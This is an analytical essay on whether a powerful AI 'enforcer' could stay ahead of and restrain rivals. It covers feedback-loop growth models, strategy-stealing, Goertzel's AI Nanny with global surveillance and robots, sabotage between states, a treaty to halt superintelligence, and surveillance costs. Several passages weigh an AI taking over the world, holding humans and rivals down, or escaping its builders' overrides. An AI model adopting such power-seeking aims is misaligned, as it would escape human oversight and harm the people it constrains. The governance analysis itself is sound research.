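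Many of these models use the equation above, in which growth equals kYʳ. Any r greater than 1 gives both superexponential growth and an asymptote. But growth can be superexponential without an asymptote. If growth is proportional to Y multiplied by the logarithm of Y, for example, the percentage rate keeps rising and the curve eventually overtakes every exponential, yet Y is finite at every moment.

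Such cases are rare if growth is continuous. They become normal once a model includes the time each round of the feedback loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. An AI has to design its successor, and the successor has to be trained before it can design the next one. If each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so there can be no asymptote.

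An asymptote requires rounds that shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In an example Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, AIs do the research that doubles computer speed and run on the faster computers, so each doubling halves the time until the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many are complete after four years. But some loops contain steps that are hard to shorten. Designing a new way to print chips can take decades, and improving the way an AI learns from large bodies of text takes months. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

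A leader can also pull away without an asymptote. Suppose each round of research squares an AI's capability, measured in some fixed unit, and every round takes the same time. A leader that begins 1.5 times as capable as its rival is 2.25 times as capable after one round, 5.1 after two, 26 after three and 657 after four. The more capable AI has a higher percentage growth rate, which is enough for it to outgrow its rival.

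Faster growth can turn the same head start into a larger lead, even if size has no effect on the growth rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that faster AI progress would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If capability doubles once a year, a leader with a six-month head start is 1.4 times as capable as a rival on the same path. If it doubles once a month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

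According to the paper, growth would quite plausibly pass through four phases. In the first, human researchers produce steady exponential progress. In the second, AIs take over more of the work, so each round of progress gets shorter and growth becomes superexponential. In the third, the rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential than in the first. In the fourth, growth levels off. The ratio between a leader with a fixed head start and its rivals would rise during the second phase, stay constant during the third and fall during the fourth.

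That last fall could undo most of what outgrowing had achieved. Suppose the two parties in the hyperbolic table each stop growing at 6,000 units because they have reached technological maturity, the point at which nearly everything that can be invented has been. The leader gets there in year 99, when it is 51 times as large as the rival. The ratio falls to 25 by year 125 and 10 by year 140, and the rival draws level in year 149. To stay ahead, the leader would need something other than better technology, such as more resources. Davidson likewise expects laggards to catch up with a leader that has reached the limits of technology, unless it has first used its lead to claim more resources.

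The size of an improvement or a lead also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved steadily in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. A player rated 2,400 has 1.2 times the rating of a player rated 2,000, but ten-to-one odds of beating them. A claim that an enforcer is some number of times as strong as a rival has to use a measure that matters for enforcement, and it isn't obvious that any general measure of intelligence does.

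### Whether the feedback loops are strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI research is already speeding itself up in this way. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training hardware. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

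In their central loop, more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They describe each of these three links with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1.

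They set the effect of research on algorithms at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the effect of algorithms on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Their figure implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The remaining link is from capability to research effort. A gain of 4.5 points then has to roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

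Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had no clearly established effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that the company's AI makes them four times as productive. That would mean a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would require the AI to make them more than nine times as productive, and the economists think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

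By this estimate, the research loop is not yet self-sustaining. It behaves as though r in the earlier arithmetic were below 1, so if outside inputs were fixed, the ratio between the leader and a smaller developer would tend to shrink. But outside inputs are not fixed, and a leading company can still widen its lead by buying hardware faster than its competitors.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason for caution about either predicting explosive growth or ruling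 it out, since measurements over a limited range can't establish whether it will eventually happen.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training method with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. As the cost of that step approaches zero, the other step accounts for almost all of the total, and further progress on the first makes hardly any difference. Shortages of data, or of computers for testing new ideas, could have a similar effect.

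They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might accelerate in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and progress more slowly elsewhere. An enforcer with this profile could get further ahead in software while its lead in factories, mines and robots stayed the same. That would make some of its tasks easier, such as finding flaws in a rival's computers, but it wouldn't help the enforcer stop a large physical army.

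However, the estimate leaves out the loop that matters most in Davidson's argument, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues say such effects are already visible within individual AI companies. They leave these effects out of the calibration because they expect larger economic loops to work more slowly, but including them would make the condition for acceleration easier to meet. A superintelligent enforcer would also be far more capable than any system behind these estimates, so the present 9% is weak evidence about how fast such an enforcer could grow.

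### If every strategy can be copied

There is also an argument, based on strategy-stealing, that leads shouldn't widen much. In game theory, strategy-stealing is a proof that the second player has no guaranteed way to win a symmetric two-player game in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

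Paul Christiano borrowed the name in 2019 for a looser claim about AI. He imagined a world where people have aligned AIs, which try to do what those people want, but unaligned AIs also exist. His strategy-stealing assumption is that the people and their AIs could copy any strategy the unaligned AIs might use to gain influence over the long-term future. If this holds, a group's final share of influence would be about the same as its starting share of resources, whether that is half or 99%.

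The same reasoning applies to an enforcer and its rivals. If the enforcer finds a way to grow by 30% a year, its rivals copy it and also grow by 30%, so shares stay roughly constant and the lead never widens. Copying helps an enforcer that already has the margin it needs, because it can keep its lead by adopting its rivals' methods too. But an enforcer that starts with too small a lead would never make up the difference by growing.

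Superexponential growth seems to contradict this, since a party with 40 units can copy everything a party with 60 does and still grow more slowly. But the smaller party may be able to share in the larger one's growth by trading with or investing in it. If it can, the two grow at the same rate and keep their shares. Davidson's leader pulls away only after it has excluded the others or made them accept terms under which they fall behind. Size alone therefore breaks the strategy-stealing assumption only if smaller parties can't join the larger economy.

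The assumption can fail in other ways, and Christiano himself discussed eleven. Rivals may be unable to copy a strategy that they can't understand or that the enforcer has kept secret. They may understand a strategy that needs a thousand organisations to act as one, but be too divided to carry it out. They may hold their own AIs back for safety by making them wait for human approval, while the enforcer acts at full speed. They may also spend more and save less than the enforcer. Each of these would let an enforcer widen its lead without starting out larger, and a superintelligence facing ordinary human institutions would probably benefit from several at once.

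Other failures would work against the enforcer. A rival might grow by seizing its neighbours' factories, or gain ground by threatening to release something that kills people and leaves machines unharmed. An enforcer told to interfere as little as possible can't copy those strategies. If it doesn't stop rivals from using them either, it needs some other growth advantage just to keep its lead.

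## Holding rivals down: what must be restrained and what it takes

A party that holds most of the world's resources doesn't have to copy a smaller party's method of growing, because it can simply stop the smaller party from using it. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, makes this remark about majorities and minorities, and he suggests taxing savers as one fairly gentle measure. Suppose everyone earns 10% a year on investments. People spend half of that, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while a group of AIs spends nothing and grows by 10%. A tax that took half of the AIs' returns would bring both groups to 5%. (The rates are invented.)

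A tax is about the lightest restraint there can be. The authority has to know roughly what each party earns and be strong enough to collect, but it doesn't have to search laboratories or ban any machine. A tax works best when the majority is clearly stronger and the minority is gaining on it slowly. Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, names two heavier options: someone could gain a large enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or governments could coordinate to prevent them.

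### From watching to dismantling

The mildest way to deal with a particular rival is to watch it and do nothing until it becomes dangerous. The enforcer has to know what the rival owns and how fast it is growing, and be able to step in before it gets too strong. In the settlement example, the danger point was 10 units of computing power. If the settlement doubles every year and the enforcer needs two years to intervene, the enforcer has to start when the settlement has 2.5 units. If the settlement doubles every month, the enforcer has to start at less than a millionth of a unit, which means acting against almost anyone who owns a computer. Watching is enough only when rivals grow slowly compared with the enforcer's reaction time.

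Forbidding particular technologies leaves the rest of a rival's economy alone. To enforce a ban on self-improving AI, for example, the enforcer must monitor laboratories and researchers' communications closely enough to recognise the forbidden work, and it must be able to close projects down. A rival can still become dangerous through an invention that nobody thought to forbid, or by building so much permitted industry that it outgrows the enforcer.

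A limit on computing power also covers unforeseen inventions, as long as they need large computers. Chips are easier to find than ideas, because few factories make advanced ones and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. The enforcer has to locate the chips, learn what they are used for and be able to switch them off. Better software undermines the limit by getting more out of the same machines. A large number of rivals can undermine it too. If the enforcer has 1,000 units of computing power and limits each settlement to 10, a hundred settlements together can have as much as the enforcer.

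A general tax or cap on growth would also cover factories, energy and money. The enforcer would have to measure whole economies, including anything their owners hide, and be able to take or block the excess. One possible reason to go this far is Carlsmith's worry that good values may lose out to "locust-like" ones that maximise growth and power for their own sake, even if technical alignment is solved. A general cap could protect slower-growing values, but it would also hold back people who threaten nobody. It would do little about the dozen people with a pathogen, who are dangerous at a size far below any cap.

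The harshest restraint is to dismantle a rival. The enforcer has to find every part of it, including backups and the people who know how to rebuild, and then overcome its defences. If the enforcer misses one copy of a dangerous program, the rival can start again. Dismantling a rival also gives everyone who sees it happen a new reason to hide what they own.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an enforcer, the AI Nanny, that would use several of these restraints. It is meant to delay the Singularity, a runaway advance in technology driven by superhuman intelligence, while people work out how to make it go well. The Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide. It would also control a very large number of robots and be connected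 to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

Goertzel would give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, and it would stay open to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its instructions. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. The journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

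These duties go well beyond a minimal mandate, but the Nanny still illustrates what happens when an enforcer limits its own growth. Goertzel accepts, as a temporary drawback, that the Nanny won't be able to make itself dramatically more intelligent. But if everyone else could go on building better minds, its lead would keep shrinking.

Suppose the Nanny's strength stays fixed for 200 years and it must always be a hundred times as strong as its strongest rival. If that rival grows by 2% a year, it becomes about 52 times as strong, so the Nanny needs an initial lead of about 5,200 to one. At 5% a year, it needs about 1.7 million to one. The Nanny could build more robots, since the inhibition covers only its intelligence, but they might not help much against a far more intelligent mind, so it has to stop anyone from building such a mind.

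People need the 200 years before the handover to learn how to build a better AI, so the Nanny has to allow the research but prevent anyone from building one early. If they solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel thinks they could be patient because life under a working Nanny would be pleasant.

His argument for trying to build one has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
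2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a predictably high chance of starting a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long limit on new technologies is undesirable.

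Goertzel says the fifth premise is a value judgement and the other four are factual claims that seem likely to him but aren't certain. To support the first, he argues that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. The first premise has to be about what humans can do without help, since the Nanny would prevent some technologies. The fifth is why he wants the Nanny to step down.

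Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon challenged the fourth premise in 2012. They suggested that a safe Nanny would require solutions to most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI, one that keeps human-friendly goals however much it improves itself. Their case is strong because the Nanny has to judge what most people would oppose, which technologies threaten it, and whether a critic is right about its instructions, and it would act on any mistake with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots.

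Goertzel's best reply is that the Nanny avoids the very hard problem of keeping goals intact through massive self-improvement. It does this by limiting its own intelligence, which is also why it has to restrain everyone else. The limit might make the Nanny easier to build safely, but it also makes it more intrusive.

He answers many other objections. Surveillance technology is advancing quickly anyway, he says, for more ordinary reasons. To set up the Nanny, either one party would have to install it without asking permission or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today, and he finds both conceivable. He sees no reason why an AI with an explicit set of goals would become greedy, since the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology. He also thinks the argument that AIs naturally seek resources and power doesn't apply to one without serious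 competitors.

Some of Goertzel's answers are weaker. When asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, he compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That works if the people being supervised have no help, but they might have their own AIs nearly as capable as the Nanny. The Nanny's builders might also install a secret override. Goertzel replies that anyone who suspected this would probably capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone finds a fatal flaw just after the Nanny takes over, when nobody can undo the mistake.

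### States that sabotage one another

States might hold one another down even if none of them is dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI superpowers are already in this position. A state that raced to build a superintelligence would endanger the others whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so they would have a reason to disable the project before it was finished. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

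The proposed ladder of responses begins with espionage and covert sabotage, then rises to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The proposal says each side should know the steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary, but still recommends putting large data centres far from cities in case one happens.

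Sabotage is possible because a frontier AI project is large and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

This suggests that spoiling a project takes less strength than ruling its owners. Suppose half of a rival's strength is enough to wreck its largest project. The enforcement margin for that task is then 0.5, and with equal technology the enforcer needs only a third of all resources. But a rival with a third of all resources could likewise wreck the machines the enforcer runs on. The enforcer therefore needs either well-protected hardware or many copies of itself before it can rely on this kind of restraint.

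Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise that states may not be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service by spying alone. They think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might eventually examine a facility's code and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing commercial or military secrets. Good inspections would also protect the owners of harmless data centres, since a rival that can't tell which one is dangerous may attack them all.

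The strongest evidence Hendrycks and colleagues offer about resistance is their argument against trying to win outright. A single government project that aimed for a monopoly on superintelligence would be visible from satellites, and its rivals would not wait for it to succeed. An enforcer under construction looks much like such a project. Its builders might promise it a minimal mandate, but other governments would have to believe that the promise is sincere and that the builders can keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff they describe to last for decades, whereas Goertzel's Nanny would hold power for two centuries.

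### An agreement to halt development

A treaty could make restraint less dependent on sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), try to solve both problems with verification and enforcement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt the advance towards superintelligence for as long as it remained too dangerous, possibly for decades.

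The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in as many other countries as possible. Members would limit the computation used to train any one AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would prevent developers from repeating some past training runs, such as the one for R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AIs.

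To check the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Investigators would combine sales records, electricity use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblower reports.

Scher and colleagues reject two easier plans. The first is for the coalition to track only new chips, which will soon far outnumber the old ones. But a large stock of unmonitored chips is dangerous even if it is a small fraction of the total. The second is for owners to volunteer their chips for monitoring. Some would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

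Even perfect knowledge of the hardware would not be enough. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then do it without approval. The largest group of chips that is safe to leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 to one in about two and a half years. Eventually home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

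They therefore also want to ban some research, which they estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to. Governments would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that the medium-sized training runs they had approved used no new methods. This is the least certain part of the plan, because a discovery takes up no space and uses no electricity, so it is hard to detect. A different approach to AI might also need so little computing power that it would go undetected under the agreement.

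If a country broke the rules openly, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its project by other means. Their time to respond would depend on what the country already owned. The agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can use today's AIs, and a country that seized its own monitored chips might advance quickly. If the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them beforehand, rebuilding could take a decade or more. Heavier restraint in advance would therefore give the coalition more time to respond.

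Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say the political will does not exist. They also say that a current AI's behaviour emerges from training and that nobody can adjust its internal settings by hand to give it a particular goal, which makes Goertzel's fourth premise harder to defend. Goertzel expected the Nanny to come from a design with explicitly written goals, and he conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny could be harder if its designers barely understood how it worked.

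### The costs of watching and the risk of mistakes

If anyone might become a threat, the enforcer has to watch everyone. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers worlds in which some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. He concludes that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require much more preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, which would transmit sound and video so that monitors could spot dangerous behaviour. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that he was describing what stabilisation would require.

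The tags might be affordable. According to the press article *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, Bostrom's paper puts the cost at less than 1% of world output if each tag costs $140. Tags for eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion. But if the population doubles, so do the cost and the amount of behaviour to examine. A ceiling on computing power would not prevent this, because people could still have children and found new settlements. To keep its workload from growing, the enforcer would have to limit population too, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

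Enforcement is easier if the danger requires something rare. Scher and colleagues can focus on chips and, at most, tens of thousands of specialists because frontier AI needs both. If a dangerous AI could run on a home computer, or a pathogen could be made with only common laboratory equipment, the enforcer would have to look almost everywhere.

Wide surveillance also produces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the world's eight billion people are planning a catastrophe, and that the enforcer's monitors flag 99% of them but also one in every thousand harmless people. The monitors would then flag 79 plotters and about eight million harmless people, so only about one suspect in 100,000 would be guilty. Any search for very rare offenders has this problem unless its false-alarm rate is extremely low. Further checks would clear most of the suspects, but they would require investigating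 about eight million people more closely. Even people who are never flagged would be free only as long as the enforcer allowed it, which some political philosophers count as a loss of freedom in itself.

Rivals that expect to be restrained may also attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. A party about to lose its chance to grow can reason the same way. Suppose a rival values an unrestricted future at 100 and life under a strict cap at 20, and would lose everything if it attacked and failed. An attack with a 30% chance of success is worth 30 to the rival, so it attacks. It would accept a milder cap if it valued life under that cap at 40.

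A strict cap is also safer for the enforcer to impose while the rival is weak. With a 10% chance of success, an attack would be worth only 10, and the rival would accept even the strict version. This favours acting early, but it is then much harder to tell which laboratories or settlements would become dangerous. The enforcer would restrain many harmless ones, and it could never observe what they would have done if left alone. If it later changes its mind, it can refund a tax or lift a limit on chips, but it may be unable to restore a society it has dismantled.

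## Where outgrowing turns into holding down

Outgrowing rivals seems to avoid all of these problems, because an enforcer that relies on it has nobody to inspect and nothing to ban. But the enforcer won't stay ahead if its rivals can copy whatever makes it grow faster, and its growth uses up resources they might have wanted. It may therefore restrain them without touching their machines, either by blocking the copying or by taking the resources first.

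### Rivals who copy

Davidson thinks his Superexponential Growth Argument, which holds that larger economies pull away from smaller ones, is pretty strong. But he concludes in his Forethought essay that a leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a concerted, well-coordinated effort to block technological diffusion, the spread of its technology to others through trade, copying, leaks or theft. He says diffusion is the part of the essay he is least certain about.

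Followers have an easier job than leaders because they can copy. During the twentieth century, China and Japan grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. Even small clues can help followers catch up. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computation spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to an AI can train their own AI on its outputs, and anyone who gets hold of a chip or a robot can take it apart.

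A calculation with invented rates shows how much copying could weaken an enforcer. Let q again be its advantage per unit of resources. Suppose its research would raise q by about 8% a year without copying. Suppose also that copying closes a fifth of the gap each year, measured as ln q. The two effects cancel when ln q = 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, so q stops rising at about 1.5. With a margin of 2, the enforcer then needs 57% of all resources, compared with 9% at q = 20. To hold q at 20, it would have to cut copying to less than 3% of the gap per year.

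Trade spreads technology too, because it affects where people build things. In Davidson's scenario, the United States has abundant AI labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. American AIs would therefore teach workers in countries such as Germany to make advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed to sell this help, the German owners might keep most of the profit. A single seller could charge far more, but the factories would still be in Germany.

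A leader that wanted to outgrow the others rather than just get rich would have to turn down some of this trade. Suppose it produces 60 units and everyone else produces 40, and a deal would give each side 10 more. Both would be richer, but the leader's share would fall from 60% to 58%. Davidson thinks that a government ban on such deals would go against many Americans' belief in freedom and prosperity, and that a small group that had seized power might be more willing to impose one.

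An enforcer with no competing companies to control can keep its inventions from spreading just by not selling them, but people would then go without medicines and machines it could easily have given them.

One reply to Davidson is that diffusion would drop sharply once AIs replaced human researchers. Hardly any humans would know the important secrets, so spies would have almost nobody to recruit. Engineers who took the leader's products apart would still work at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times as fast as technology does today, a rival that took a year to copy a product would then be behind by the equivalent of a hundred years of progress at today's pace.

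The reply is convincing if the rivals have no comparable AIs. If they do, and their AIs also copy a hundred times as fast, the year shrinks to less than four days, and the rivals are again only one year of ordinary progress behind. AIs can already work out a lot from clues. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its studies of AIs that anyone can download, reports that one such AI turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. So the effect of automation on diffusion depends mostly on how far behind the rivals' AIs are.

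### How fast AI leads erode

Epoch AI has tracked which model scores highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. After that, 17 models held the top position up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

This count makes leads look shorter than they are because it tracks models rather than the companies that make them. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. Some of the other changes at the top reflected score differences within the margin of error. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. An enforcer that kept improving itself would be more like a company or a country in this respect than like a single model.

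Another measure of diffusion is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the leading model. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. An earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025 found an average of three months.

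The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such a gap as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

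A lead of a few months would be very short for an enforcer that expects to do its job for centuries. But these figures come from companies that sell access to their models and publish some of what they learn, so they are weak evidence of how fast an AI that did neither would lose its lead.

They also leave open how much of a lead comes from knowledge and how much from hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with a tenth of their competitors' computing power can keep up by using it more efficiently. The poorer companies can try to invent better methods, but the richer ones run more experiments and can pay for the best researchers. The poorer companies can also copy others' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But richer companies copy from poorer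 ones too, and using a copied method still requires a new training run, which may take three months while the leader moves on.

Training on a leader's outputs seems to help followers the most. The essay tentatively estimates that it lets them reach the same broad abilities with several times less computation. It works less well for much smaller models, and a leader can prevent it by keeping its strongest models to itself. Epoch AI thinks these methods together probably don't make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, though it considers the evidence limited. If that is also true for an enforcer, a lead in hardware would last longer than a lead in ideas.

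### Export controls

A leader can also slow diffusion by restricting access to hardware. Forethought's example is the American export controls on AI chips. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend these controls to pull ahead of authoritarian countries.

The controls seem to have some effect. According to Epoch AI, they hamper Chinese companies, which are also held back by China's lag in making its own chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to the essay, the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Its forecast beyond that is less certain, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and China may eventually make enough good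 chips of its own.

Davidson looked for a route to dominance without aggression, yet the version he thinks most probable relies on a policy meant to limit what other countries can build. The policy also restricts companies inside the leading country that want to sell chips abroad. A limited enforcer that did the same would need to watch sales, search shipments and punish smugglers, much as it would if it had openly capped its rivals' computing power.

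The enforcer could avoid this by guarding only its own machines. It would not sell its chips but would let others make and trade their own. Its lead would then depend on how quickly rivals could do without it, and owning more resources than they do would be the safest way to make up for any loss.

### Building ahead of every newcomer

Growth can shut rivals out even if they have all the leader's knowledge. The Second Circuit, an American appeals court, considered such a case in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). The company, known as Alcoa, made more than 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States, and imports supplied the rest. Between 1912 and 1934 it grew from two ingot plants to five, and its annual output rose from less than 42 million pounds to about 327 million. Nobody else in the country made any ingot in that time, although there were one or two failed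 attempts to enter the industry.

Alcoa said it had never excluded anyone, and that it had found new uses for aluminium and made sure it could meet the demand. The judges were willing to assume that its conduct after 1912 had been honest, but still held that it had monopolised the market. They reasoned that nothing had forced Alcoa to keep doubling its capacity before others could enter. They thought the most effective way to shut competitors out was "progressively to embrace each new opportunity as it opened" and to meet every newcomer with capacity that was already part of a large, experienced organisation.

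This reasoning applies only to ingot. Alcoa had used unlawful methods up to 1912, and the appeals court also found an unlawful price squeeze in aluminium sheet, according to a later ruling in the same litigation, the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950).

The obvious objection is that the decision punishes success. The judges acknowledged this concern themselves, writing that a competitor the law has urged to compete "must not be turned upon when he wins". They accepted that a company might innocently end up with a monopoly, for example by outlasting active competitors through greater skill, or because the market had room for only one plant. They didn't think this described Alcoa. But it is hard to say what Alcoa should have done. If it had left some demand unmet so that a competitor could appear, its customers would have had less aluminium in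 the meantime.

Later American rulings mostly supported the objection. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished the wilful acquisition or maintenance of monopoly power from growth that comes from a better product, business skill or historical accident. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against DuPont, which had a cheaper process for making a white pigment, refused to license it, and was building enough capacity to supply much of the expected growth in demand. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that having monopoly power is lawful unless the firm also engages in anticompetitive conduct.

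On the 1945 view, an enforcer that filled every new opening before its rivals could reach it would be excluding them, but on the later view it would only be competing, as long as it had a reason to build other than keeping them out. Intent did matter in another part of the 1945 case. The government claimed, unsuccessfully, that Alcoa had bought up water power sites and deposits of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, to keep them from others. The Second Circuit said the bauxite purchases were innocent if Alcoa honestly believed it would need the ore, and the trial judge had believed the company's officers.

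A test of intent would hardly limit an enforcer, because one that honestly believed it might someday need every asteroid to stay ahead could take them all and still pass. Antitrust law also exists mainly to protect customers and competition within a market. A company that can't make aluminium can invest in something else, but a settlement that finds every source of energy already claimed has no alternative.

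### "Enough, and as good"

Philosophers have a test for this that doesn't depend on intent. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. Someone who takes a long drink from a river harms nobody, because the rest of the river is still there.

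Read strictly, the rule might forbid all ownership of anything scarce. Robert Nozick described the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Whoever takes the last piece of land breaks the rule by leaving nothing for the next person. Whoever took the piece before that also broke it, because they made others worse off by leaving them unable to take any land without breaking the rule. The same argument applies to every earlier claim, back to the first. Nozick therefore preferred the weaker condition that taking something must not leave others worse off overall. They may lose the chance to own it if they gain enough in other ways.

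Whether an enforcer leaves its rivals "worse off" depends on the baseline, the situation we compare with what actually happened. At least three baselines are plausible. The first is what the rivals had just before the enforcer acted. The second, which is close to Nozick's, is what they would have had if the enforcer had not been there. The third is what they would have had if it had cooperated with them, by sharing the invention, continuing the trade or dividing the asteroid. The table applies all three to four things an enforcer might do to get or stay ahead.

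| Are rivals worse off if the enforcer... | Than before it acted? | Than without an enforcer? | Than if it had cooperated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps an invention secret | No | No | Yes |
| refuses to trade | Only if they traded before | Only if they had come to depend on it | Yes |
| claims one empty asteroid of many | No | Hardly | Hardly |
| claims the last empty asteroid | No | Yes | Yes |

Nozick discussed a case much like the secret invention. A medical researcher makes a new drug from materials that anyone can get, and will sell it only on his own terms. Others can still buy the materials and make the same discovery, so he has taken nothing from them. The enforcer's secrets are just as harmless to its rivals' growth if it lets them make the same discoveries themselves, but it is holding them down if it sabotages their research.

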